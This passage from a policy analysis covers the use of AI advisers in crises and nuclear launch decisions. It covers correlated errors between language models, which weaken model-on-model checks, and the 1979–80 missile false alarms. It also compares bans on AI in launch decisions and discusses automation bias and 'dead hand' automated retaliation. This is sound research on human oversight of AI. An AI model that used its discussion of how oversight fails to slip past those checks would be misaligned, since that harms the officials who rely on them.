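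More accurate models also tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models.

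Better models can still make a better pair, even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose error rates fall from 5 to 2 per cent while the correlation doubles to 0.5. The two models would be wrong together about 1 per cent of the time, down from 1.4. But the second model would expose only about half of the first one's mistakes, so it would add less as a check.

Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent voters the panel was worth. If k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors,

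effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. A minister who hears that nine models agree should therefore treat this as agreement between roughly two independent opinions.

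Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators across three sets of questions, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This suggests that people share fewer mistakes than models do, but the comparison favours people because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, while estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only a little over 2 per cent. So a government that wants to know how often every model on its panel will fail at once has to test them all on the same cases. Seventeen is a small number, and models released since June would probably solve some of those problems.

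A majority vote can also discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though sometimes perhaps by luck. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. This is a reason for a crisis team to show the minister a minority answer alongside the majority one. Showing it takes a few seconds, but the minister may then need several minutes to decide whether it is right.

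A model's certainty doesn't show that its answer is right, even when other models agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to science questions and consistently repeated them when asked again. The sample was only 46 questions, some of which may have been faulty.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Staff ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the cutter turned first" and "the supply boat turned first". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test takes seconds, but it misses the more dangerous case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

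All of these studies measured mistakes that the models made when the input was accurate. In a crisis, the input may be false. If a sailor misreported which vessel turned, two models with no errors in common would both repeat the false report.

### Heat and radar

Missile warning is the best-documented case of independent channels under time pressure. Sunlight or a fire can trigger a false alarm from a satellite that detects heat. Radar detects solid objects, so sunlight doesn't affect it, but it can produce false alarms of its own. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Warning systems use both kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology, because one fault is unlikely to produce a false heat signal and a false radar object on the same path.

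Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the process for the Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how it worked at the time.

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. They send their data directly to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command center; and that center's backup.
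2. If the data are ambiguous or threatening, duty officers at the four posts join a missile display conference by phone.
3. Radars look for the missiles themselves. Coastal radars should find missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and northern radars should find land-based missiles several minutes later.
4. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers and starts the first steps to protect the forces.
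5. If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the president.

Some of this work runs in parallel. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how NORAD's director contacted sensor sites while the Pentagon opened the conference. But extra staff cannot remove the wait for radar, because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the radar's horizon.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place. So the senior people, whose time was scarcest, dealt with very few of the alarms.

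One of the four came on 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, that one of three West Coast radars had reported a submarine missile "with high confidence". The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, found the phone call about the alarm "chilling" and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

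### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Declassified records show how long officers took to resolve the next alarms, and what the forces did in the meantime.

| Alarm | What showed there was no attack | Time taken | What forces did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979: a simulated mass attack on live screens | Satellites and radars had detected no launches | About 1 minute to the first doubts; 6 to 8 minutes to a firm answer | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
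| 5 and 6 March 1980: test data passed on as real | Staff monitoring the tests recognised the errors | Almost none | Nothing |
| 14 March 1980: real Soviet test launches | Further tracking put the impact in the Soviet Union | 5 minutes of conference | SAC changed its readiness; the airborne command post began to roll |
| 3 June 1980: up to 2,020 missiles on some screens | Sensors had detected nothing, and the screens disagreed | Minutes to a shared conclusion; 33 minutes to the end of the alert | Bomber crews started engines; a Pacific command plane took off |
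| 6 June 1980: the same fault again | The same | About 2 minutes to NORAD's answer; 17 minutes to the end of the alert | Bomber crews started engines |

The November alarm began during a software test. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff had planned to simulate a world war on an off-line backup, but the simulated attack reached the live system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure.

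In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explaining the incident to President Carter. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw signs that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had found none, and the satellites showed no launches. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack "in less than six minutes".

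The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Brown's six minutes probably end when the conference reached its conclusion, and the eight when NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. The two counts may also start at slightly different moments. A later National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes, but says NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway". The headline probably omits a "no" by mistake, because Brown and the Air Force history both report the opposite.

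Those two minutes could matter, because estimates for launch under attack suggest a president would have only about eight minutes if missiles came from nearby submarines. But the officers had good reason for doubt after one minute, and a president who had heard that doubt would have been much less likely to act on what the screens showed.

In a well-known story, Brzezinski was a minute from waking Carter when Odom called to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive quotes it from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had heard it from Brzezinski and placed it in November 1979. That date is hard to reconcile with officers having doubts within sixty seconds. The story's details, a call at three in the morning and a count that rose from hundreds of missiles to more than two thousand, seem to match June 1980 at least as well.

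The two alarms of early March caused no trouble because officers were expecting tests. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer processed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and NORAD opened a conference within about a minute. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test that staff had announced to everyone involved 72 hours before.

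Two channels can both confirm that a missile exists without showing where it is going. The missiles in the alarm of 14 March were real, so a second sensor would not have settled it. The Soviet Union had launched them from near the Kuril Islands, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference opened. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the conference ended after five minutes, when tracking showed that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

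The June alarms came from a faulty chip in a computer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. The computer constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, to show that the lines worked, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen showed 2 missiles on 3 June, then 200. In less than two minutes SAC sent bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards it listed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

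NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no attack. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but the conference lasted until minute 32 and SAC's alert until minute 33. The senators worried about this delay because people searching for the source of a false signal might handle a real attack badly if one followed.

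Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, says this led to another threat assessment conference. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote the same day, says the response stayed below that level.

In November and June the sensors worked properly, but the computers between the sensors and the screens introduced errors. Officers recognised the errors because they could also get the sensor data by another route. An AI adviser similarly sits between the original reports and the minister. A duty officer who can open all eleven reports can check the adviser's summary against them, which a second model that reads only the summary cannot do.

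SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. After June, SAC added a check to this procedure. Hart and Goldwater write that under most conditions the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. A June talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, appears to record the same change. Bombers had only a few minutes to escape an attack, so the time spent on the comparison mattered. SAC accepted the delay even though alerting the crews was only a precaution and could be reversed.

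These cases all ended well, which may make the system look safer than it was. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a serious political crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

### Certainty for presidents, speed for soldiers

The 2011 missile-warning manual, SI 534-16, sets different standards for different users. Hayes quotes its requirement that warning of an attack on North America be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" because there is "little room for error". Regional commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, as the rule on pressing the button twice showed.

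The difference makes sense because the two kinds of user do different things with a warning. Let q be the chance that a report is false, F the harm from acting on a false report, and D the harm from waiting when the report is true. Acting before confirmation is better when

(1 − q) × D > q × F

If one report in five is false, soldiers should still run for shelter, because a false alarm wastes perhaps ten minutes and a late warning could kill them. A nuclear launch based on a false report could kill millions, so leaders should wait for confirmation unless the chance of a false report is extremely small or waiting would be nearly as terrible.

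The central missile warning center still verifies regional units' reports. It hears the voice reports at the same time as the soldiers do, so it checks them during the response without delaying it.

The manual's sensor ratings also show commanders when a second channel is missing. Each type of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area a threat could come from, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent. An AI adviser's page could carry a similar warning, such as "no second source for this translation". A minister could read it in two seconds and choose a more cautious option.

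Hayes doubts that a standard of unambiguous warning is realistic. He argues that real information is usually degraded, and that procedures that assume otherwise may mislead the people who follow them. Even according to the manual, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The strategic and regional systems also use the same infrared satellites, so a fault in them could affect both.

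### People who work without the AI

Most questions in a crisis cannot be checked against a sensor such as radar. The usual alternative is a group of people who answer the same question without seeing the AI adviser's output. If they read that output first, they may adopt its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the adviser is right.

Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar division in 1980. They wanted one organisation to judge whether the country was under attack and another to manage the response, because the two tasks need different judgments at a moment of great tension. They found nobody who disagreed, but almost no formal study of the question. The adviser at the reef does both jobs, since it summarises the reports and proposes the options. A government could at least have a separate team summarise the reports.

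The human team can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the hurried team is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The Air Force's DASH-3 sprint suggests that people under pressure can do even worse.

| Second channel | Both wrong | Channels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Another model: 5% error rate, correlation of 0.25 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Human team: 20% error rate, independent | 1% | 23% |

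The human team lets fewer mistakes through than the second model does, but it disagrees with the adviser more than three times as often. At 15 minutes per disagreement, the team would add an average of about three and a half minutes per case, compared with one for the second model. The adviser would also be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements with the team. After a few months, officials might stop listening to the team and miss the adviser's mistakes in the other four.

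A government can reduce the delay by giving the team a narrower question. A linguist who checks only which vessel turned first will probably be faster and more accurate than a team that redoes the whole summary. But the government then has to guess correctly which facts matter most, and it loses the chance that a fresh team will notice something nobody asked about.

An appointed critic, whose job is to argue against the recommendation, takes less time. The critic could prepare while the duty officer calls the minister, then speak for three minutes, which would be the only delay. A good critic might notice that the adviser never suggested asking a neutral coastguard to collect the damaged boat. But a critic who works from the adviser's page has the same data as everyone else, so won't find the mistranslated verb. The minister may also discount objections from someone assigned to make them.

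Both kinds of human channel need people who are ready before the crisis. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for leave and training. Keeping a team of three on duty at all times takes 15 to 18. All of them need security clearances, the right languages and access to the original reports. They also need regular practice without the AI, which may be hard to arrange if the government bought the AI to reduce its staff.

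A linguist on call at home is cheaper, but if she needs 20 minutes to reach a secure terminal at the reef ministry, her 12-minute check finishes at minute 32. A minister who waits for her result before starting to consider the decision gives the order at minute 42, two minutes after the window closes.

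## Bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions

A rule that no AI system may order a nuclear strike gives nobody an extra task during a crisis, unlike a check that requires the linguist to listen to a recording. The ban can delay a decision only by the time a machine would have saved by doing the forbidden job. Any delay therefore depends on which job the ban covers and how people would do it without AI.

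### Five jobs that a ban could cover

AI could do at least five jobs on the way to a nuclear launch:

- assessing warning data, which means working out whether the sensors have seen a missile and where it is going
- choosing targets
- recommending a response
- deciding to launch
- executing the launch, from sending the order to firing the missile

An AI adviser does only the first three. A ban limited to deciding and executing would still allow every AI adviser, including one that tells the president that an attack is under way and only one response makes sense.

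### What the existing texts cover

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, and it doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it.

A month later, the defense act for fiscal 2025 became law. It includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, among them the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The statement mainly concerns executing a launch, and it guides the Defense Department but carries no penalty.

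In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of command systems that contain AI, a broader demand than the one in the Lima statement. But the resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 has the firmest wording on the decision to launch. According to the Arms Control Association, it would prohibit using AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the clause as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which sounds more like a ban on using AI to carry out the launch. The two bans would differ if a president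 decided to launch and software then sent the order to the missile crews.

Senator Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would forbid using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" and for executing a launch. The ban does not mention the decision to launch. Another section covers that decision by making it department policy that AI may support analysis and recommendations but may not replace accountable human judgment on the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee left the targeting ban out of its draft. Gillibrand was one of nine senators who voted against that draft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026).

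| Text | Jobs it reserves for people | Jobs it leaves open to AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Deciding | The other four, by silence | Political statement |
| Defense act for fiscal 2025 | Executing, and by implication deciding | Recommending, targets, warning | Law, as a statement of policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Deciding, with human oversight of command systems | Recommending and warning, under oversight | Adopted, not binding |
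| Senate committee's clause | Deciding, and perhaps executing | Recommending, targets, warning | Proposal |
| Gillibrand's bill | Targets and executing; deciding through a policy section | Recommending and warning | In committee |

Other proposals word the ban slightly differently. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would prohibit using AI to deploy nuclear weapons, according to Responsible Statecraft. MeriTalk reports that the HALO Act would forbid removing humans from decisions on nuclear use. That is a weak requirement, since a system that left one officer to press a button would meet it.

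The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review predates all of these and has the broadest American wording. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" extends to warning data and recommendations. But the promise only requires that a person take part, which someone could do by just forwarding a machine's conclusion.

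None of the texts in the table forbids AI from recommending a launch or assessing a warning. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He writes that governments have no agreed definitions or means of accountability, and that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice.

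### The time cost against two baselines

Under present American procedure, the president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons and military crews carry out the order, so banning AI from making that decision adds no step or delay.

The ban makes a response slower than an automated one. The timetable below shows by how much, with every entry in minutes after the enemy launch. It takes the flight times and the seven-minute launch sequence from earlier estimates. The other durations are invented, though the operators' two minutes match a scenario in *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023).

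| Event | Attack from Russia | Attack from nearby submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Operators finish assessing the data | 3 | 3 |
| President is on the line | 7 | 7 |
| Radar confirms the missiles | 10 | 4 |
| President decides, after six minutes with a confirmed warning | 16 | 13 |
| American missiles are safely away | 23 | 20 |
| Enemy warheads land | 30 | 15 |

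An automated system that waited for radar would have launched its missiles by minute 17 in the first case and minute 11 in the second. The ban therefore delays the launch by six or nine minutes.

In the Russian case those six minutes make no difference, because the president's order also comes in time, with seven minutes to spare. In the submarine case the automated missiles escape four minutes before the warheads land, but the president's order comes five minutes too late. Under the ban, the country then loses its chance to fire any land-based missiles that the submarines can hit. A president could still meet that deadline by ordering the launch at minute 8, one minute after joining the call.

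An automated system could launch even sooner, at minute 8 in both cases, if it fired on satellite data alone. But it would then skip the confirmation that dual phenomenology is meant to provide.

### What happens as the ban widens

Extending the ban to execution adds little time, because crews already confirm that an order is genuine and then fire. This might take a minute or so of the seven minutes.

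A ban on AI recommendations would also add little delay in the first half-hour. The president chooses from plans that staff prepared long before, so AI could save time only by shortening the briefing. In a war that lasted for days, the delay could be longer, because staff would have to write new options as the situation changed.

Targeting is similar, because staff choose most targets in peacetime, when an extra week doesn't delay any launch. Gillibrand's ban would therefore slow preparation rather than launches, except against targets that move. A mobile missile launcher might leave its hiding place before people found it in satellite pictures. That would be a real military loss, although a president under attack would probably have more urgent uses for those minutes than hunting a launcher that had already fired.

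A ban on AI in warning analysis, by contrast, could slow the present procedure too. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. A broadly worded ban might force operators to stop using software they rely on.

A ban would also give up future gains in decision time. If AI cut the operators' two minutes to a few seconds, the president would join the call at about minute 5 instead of minute 7. The latest moment for an order that saves the land-based missiles is minute 23 if the attack comes from Russia and minute 8 if it comes from nearby submarines. The president would therefore have about 18 minutes instead of 16 in the first case, and about 3 minutes instead of 1 in the second.

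| | President's time on the line before the last useful moment | With AI assessing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from Russia | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Attack from nearby submarines | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

The same two minutes add an eighth to the president's time in one case and triple it in the other. So the objection that a ban would slow the response has some force against a ban on using AI to analyze warnings. It fails against a ban on letting AI make the launch decision, when measured against today's procedure.

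AI could make missile warnings more accurate as well as faster. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which reduces false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other tools could compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect abnormal readings from a failing sensor. AI in the warning system might therefore reduce the number of false alarms that reach a president.

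The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The commander was talking about the analysis of large data streams and did not specify how much of that work was missile warning.

The Senate clause could unintentionally restrict the use of AI in warning analysis. If the final law forbids using AI "for" a launch decision, a cautious lawyer might ask whether the ban covers software that prepares the president's warning. The committee probably doesn't intend this, since the same bill urges the department to maximize its use of AI. A sentence expressly permitting warning analysis would resolve the question without adding any time in a crisis.

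### The case for an automatic response

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need an automated system to respond to a nuclear attack. They repeated the case in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time between the first warning and the first explosion.
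2. At some point the time left is too short for a president to receive the warning, decide and send an order.
3. An enemy who believes this may think a surprise attack could succeed, especially one that kills the president first.
4. A system that detects the attack and carries out responses chosen beforehand removes that hope, so the enemy is less likely to attack.

A president who approved retaliation in advance would still have made the decision, but months earlier and in calm conditions. A commander who switches on a missile-defence system similarly approves its launches in advance, even when the enemy missile is 90 seconds away. Anyone who accepts advance approval for interceptors needs a reason to reject it for retaliation.

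One reason for these bans is that a nuclear missile fired on a false warning cannot be called back and could start the war it was meant to prevent. An interceptor fired at a false target may land in the sea, although the Patriot accidents show that it can also kill. An American study from around 1960, in the National Security Archive (2019) collection, noted that bombers could turn round but missiles could not, and called it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning.

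The Soviet Union built a more cautious system, Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand. In most accounts, leaders switched it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Because the system waited for explosions, a faulty satellite couldn't set it off. Its defenders say it also reduced the pressure to hurry, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if everyone in the capital died could wait to see whether a warning was real.

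This argument is better than the one for firing on warning, and it reverses the speed objection, since the automation would give the leader more time. But Perimeter kept people at the last step, so such a system may not need AI. It also has to distinguish between a nuclear attack and an accident, and between leaders who have died and leaders whose telephones have failed.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College make a more general case against human control at high speed. They write about conventional war, in which sensors and drones require decisions faster than people can make them. They argue that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the AI proposes, or change the system's settings without permission. The AI would then make the decisions, with humans only formally in charge, and the officers' shortcuts would make it work worse than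 if nobody had interfered.

Their argument is about throughput over a long stream of decisions. A president faces one enormous decision, so bundling can't help. The argument fits the warning operators much better. In 1979 and 1980, the operators had about seven routine conferences a day, and newer sensors produce far more data. Automation bias may also grow with each correct "no attack" verdict.

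Apart from any effect on decision time, a public ban on automated launch may weaken deterrence by removing one response an enemy might have feared. The Reagan administration's 1981 directive said the United States should not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. How much a ban matters for deterrence depends on what else the enemy has to fear, and American submarines are a large part of that.

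### Submarines and silos that survive

Submarines at sea can retaliate later even if an enemy destroys every land-based missile, so the nine minutes that automation would save matter much less.

More land-based missiles may survive than the argument for haste assumes. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. In 1979 William Odom raised the problem of empty silos as an objection to launch under attack. He also thought warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack.

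That reply is incomplete, because submarines protect the weapons but not the person who orders their use. Lowther and McGiffin's argument is strongest if the first missiles kill the president and cut communications, since the submarine crews may then survive but receive no valid order.

A country can prepare for the loss of its government without giving the launch decision to AI. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letters set the response in advance, as an automated system would, but a naval officer with days to gather evidence carries it out.

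Falcone and colleagues favour another solution, "decide under attack", which the retired admiral James Winnefeld had proposed. On receiving a warning, the president may order a delayed strike. If the warning proves false, the president cancels the strike. If the president dies or loses contact, the forces carry out the order. The president still has to make a decision within the window, but gains hours to correct a mistake.

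One danger of the proposal, which the paper partly acknowledges, is that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems at once and then cut communications so that no cancellation could get through. The paper argues that nothing has exploded after a false warning, so other means of communication should still work. That seems likely but not certain, and a great deal would depend on it.

The pressure to hurry also comes from policy. A Carter administration critique in the National Security Archive's collection said a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, kept the option because he thought it strengthened deterrence. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would reinforce an existing prohibition on lowering the alert level of land-based missiles, according to the Center for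 Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The bill would therefore reserve the launch decision for a person while preserving that alert level, a major reason for the person to rush.

### False alarms without a president

A well-designed machine might have resolved the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 faster than people did. The worry is that a machine could fail in a way nobody had anticipated, with no person involved in the decision to notice that the result looked wrong.

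A rough calculation shows how reliable an automated launch system would have to be. Suppose the system would deter a surprise attack that otherwise has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and that a mistaken launch would be about as bad as that attack because the other side would fire back. Automation is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year.

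Nobody could show from experience that the system's yearly risk of an accident is below 1 in 10,000. After n years without an accident, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below 3/n, so the system would need 30,000 accident-free years. Engineers can simulate many years in an afternoon, but Falcone and colleagues note that real missile launches are rare, so simulations would depend on intelligence about enemy weapons that may be wrong. A model trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one.

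By the same rule, about 65 years of missile warning without a mistaken launch show only that the yearly risk under human control is probably below 5 per cent. The case against automation therefore has to rest partly on reasons to trust people more than machines in situations new to both. One such reason is that a person can ask whether an attack makes sense. Similarly, Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

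Automation could also help prevent a launch. Kimball suggests that the nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. None of the launch bans would obviously forbid a system that can only stop a launch. Such a system would add almost no time unless it triggered. But if it triggered wrongly during a real attack, it could disarm the country, so military planners would want a way to override it.

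### A warning with only one plausible reading

Suppose the president joins the call and sees an AI summary on the screen: "Attack in progress. Twelve missiles. Confidence 96 per cent." Satellites have recorded twelve heat sources, but one radar has tracked only three objects and a second is out of service. The software has combined these data into a single assessment. The president asks the operator whether the warning could be a mistake, but the operator cannot see the underlying data.

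Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional operator in almost this position. The sergeant used to check each alarm against the raw sensor output. After a modernisation, he no longer has access to that output and has less than two minutes to evaluate and report the warning.

If the president orders a launch after software has settled the only question in doubt, the order does not break a ban on AI deciding, because a person chose the response and people carried it out. Requiring human sign-off would not help much, since the president has nothing to check the software's answer against.

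The confidence figure can mislead even if the software is extremely accurate. Imagine that it wrongly reports an attack only once in 10,000 events and never misses a real one. At the 1979–80 rate of about 2,500 routine events a year, it would produce one false attack every four years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, then

chance that an alarm is real = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.25) ≈ 0.4%

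On the worst day of a crisis, the chance of a real attack might be 1 in 100. With about seven events that day, the expected number of false attacks is 0.0007, and

chance that an alarm is real = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0007) ≈ 93%

The software and the sensor data are the same in both cases, so almost all the difference comes from a political judgment about how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the software includes that judgment in a single number, it takes over the part of the decision that a president is best placed to make. Even a 93 per cent probability of an attack leaves about one chance in fifteen of launching when there is none. The real chance could be higher, because in a crisis a rival may move or test missiles, and a third party may try to fake an attack.

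A ban on AI in warning analysis would prevent this, but in the submarine case worked out earlier, it would cut the president's time from three minutes back to one and remove the tools that filter out false tracks. A rule with smaller drawbacks would require the summary to show each sensor's result separately, any missing sensor, and the best explanation other than an attack. In the example, the screen would show "satellites 12, radar 3, second radar out of service; possible missile test".

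Reading that might take twenty seconds. In the tightest case, the president would then have two minutes and forty seconds left, compared with one minute without AI. The operator would also need the raw data and someone to phone who could interpret it.

The rule has limits. If the same model writes both explanations, it may get both wrong. A summary that always offers an innocent explanation will offer one during a real attack, and the resulting doubt would help the attacker. The software could also make the opposite mistake, reporting a sensor fault and hiding the three real missiles. Separate sensor results would help with that error too, because the radar's count would still be on the screen.

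Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring something like this. Besides its bans, it would give the accountable decision-maker access to the information needed to understand the basis for important AI outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". Showing that the radar detected three objects and the satellites twelve is feasible even if, as a contractor could argue, nobody can fully explain how a large model reached its conclusion.

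## Testing, certification and training before a crisis

A president with sixteen minutes to decide has no time to find out how often the warning software is wrong, so someone has to do that earlier. There are four main ways to prepare. Evaluation measures how often an AI adviser makes mistakes, and of what kind. Authorisation, which the Pentagon calls an authority to operate, determines whether the software may run on a government network. Training teaches users where the adviser tends to fail, and exercises let them rehearse a crisis with the safeguards on.

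None of this takes time during a crisis, but evaluation and authorisation can delay a new model's introduction, which may matter a great deal if a crisis comes first.

### What the January memorandum orders

Four of Hegseth's orders in the Department of War memorandum bear on this preparation:

- The department's chief digital and AI office must arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. Future purchases must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion".
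- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in authorisation, testing, certification, contracting and hiring.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that no statute imposes, and may send other obstacles up for "immediate resolution".
- The seven pace-setting projects must report each month on "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time".

The first two orders and half of the fourth concern fielding speed. Hegseth doesn't define "operational cycle time", but for Agent Network, the project on AI agents for decision support, it most naturally means how fast decisions are made.

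The board's power is harder to classify. Hegseth grants it in a paragraph about policies that hold up "rapid experimentation and fielding", but the wording doesn't limit it to those policies. A departmental rule requiring an officer to sign off on an adviser's recommendations is also non-statutory, so the board could presumably waive that too. Still, Hegseth's objection about speed is mostly about getting software into use sooner, which he treats as a military matter in itself. In a January speech reported by Air University, he said that barriers in authorisation and testing are "now treated as operational risks".

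Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law quoted by WashingtonExec (2026), calls 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that spent years building its testing frameworks. She also notes that the memorandum lists no other controls to make up for the requirements the board waives. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, which largely supports the strategy, proposes filling that gap by pairing each waiver with continuous evaluation.

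The board can't waive the assessments ordered in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025). But the section doesn't require a model to pass before it is used, and the department can miss its deadlines. The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team that must write the assessment framework, but *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported in mid-August that it had not done so.

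President Trump's June directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay" and to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". The 30-day deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the directive comes from Hegseth and is not in the published text.

### Where the months go

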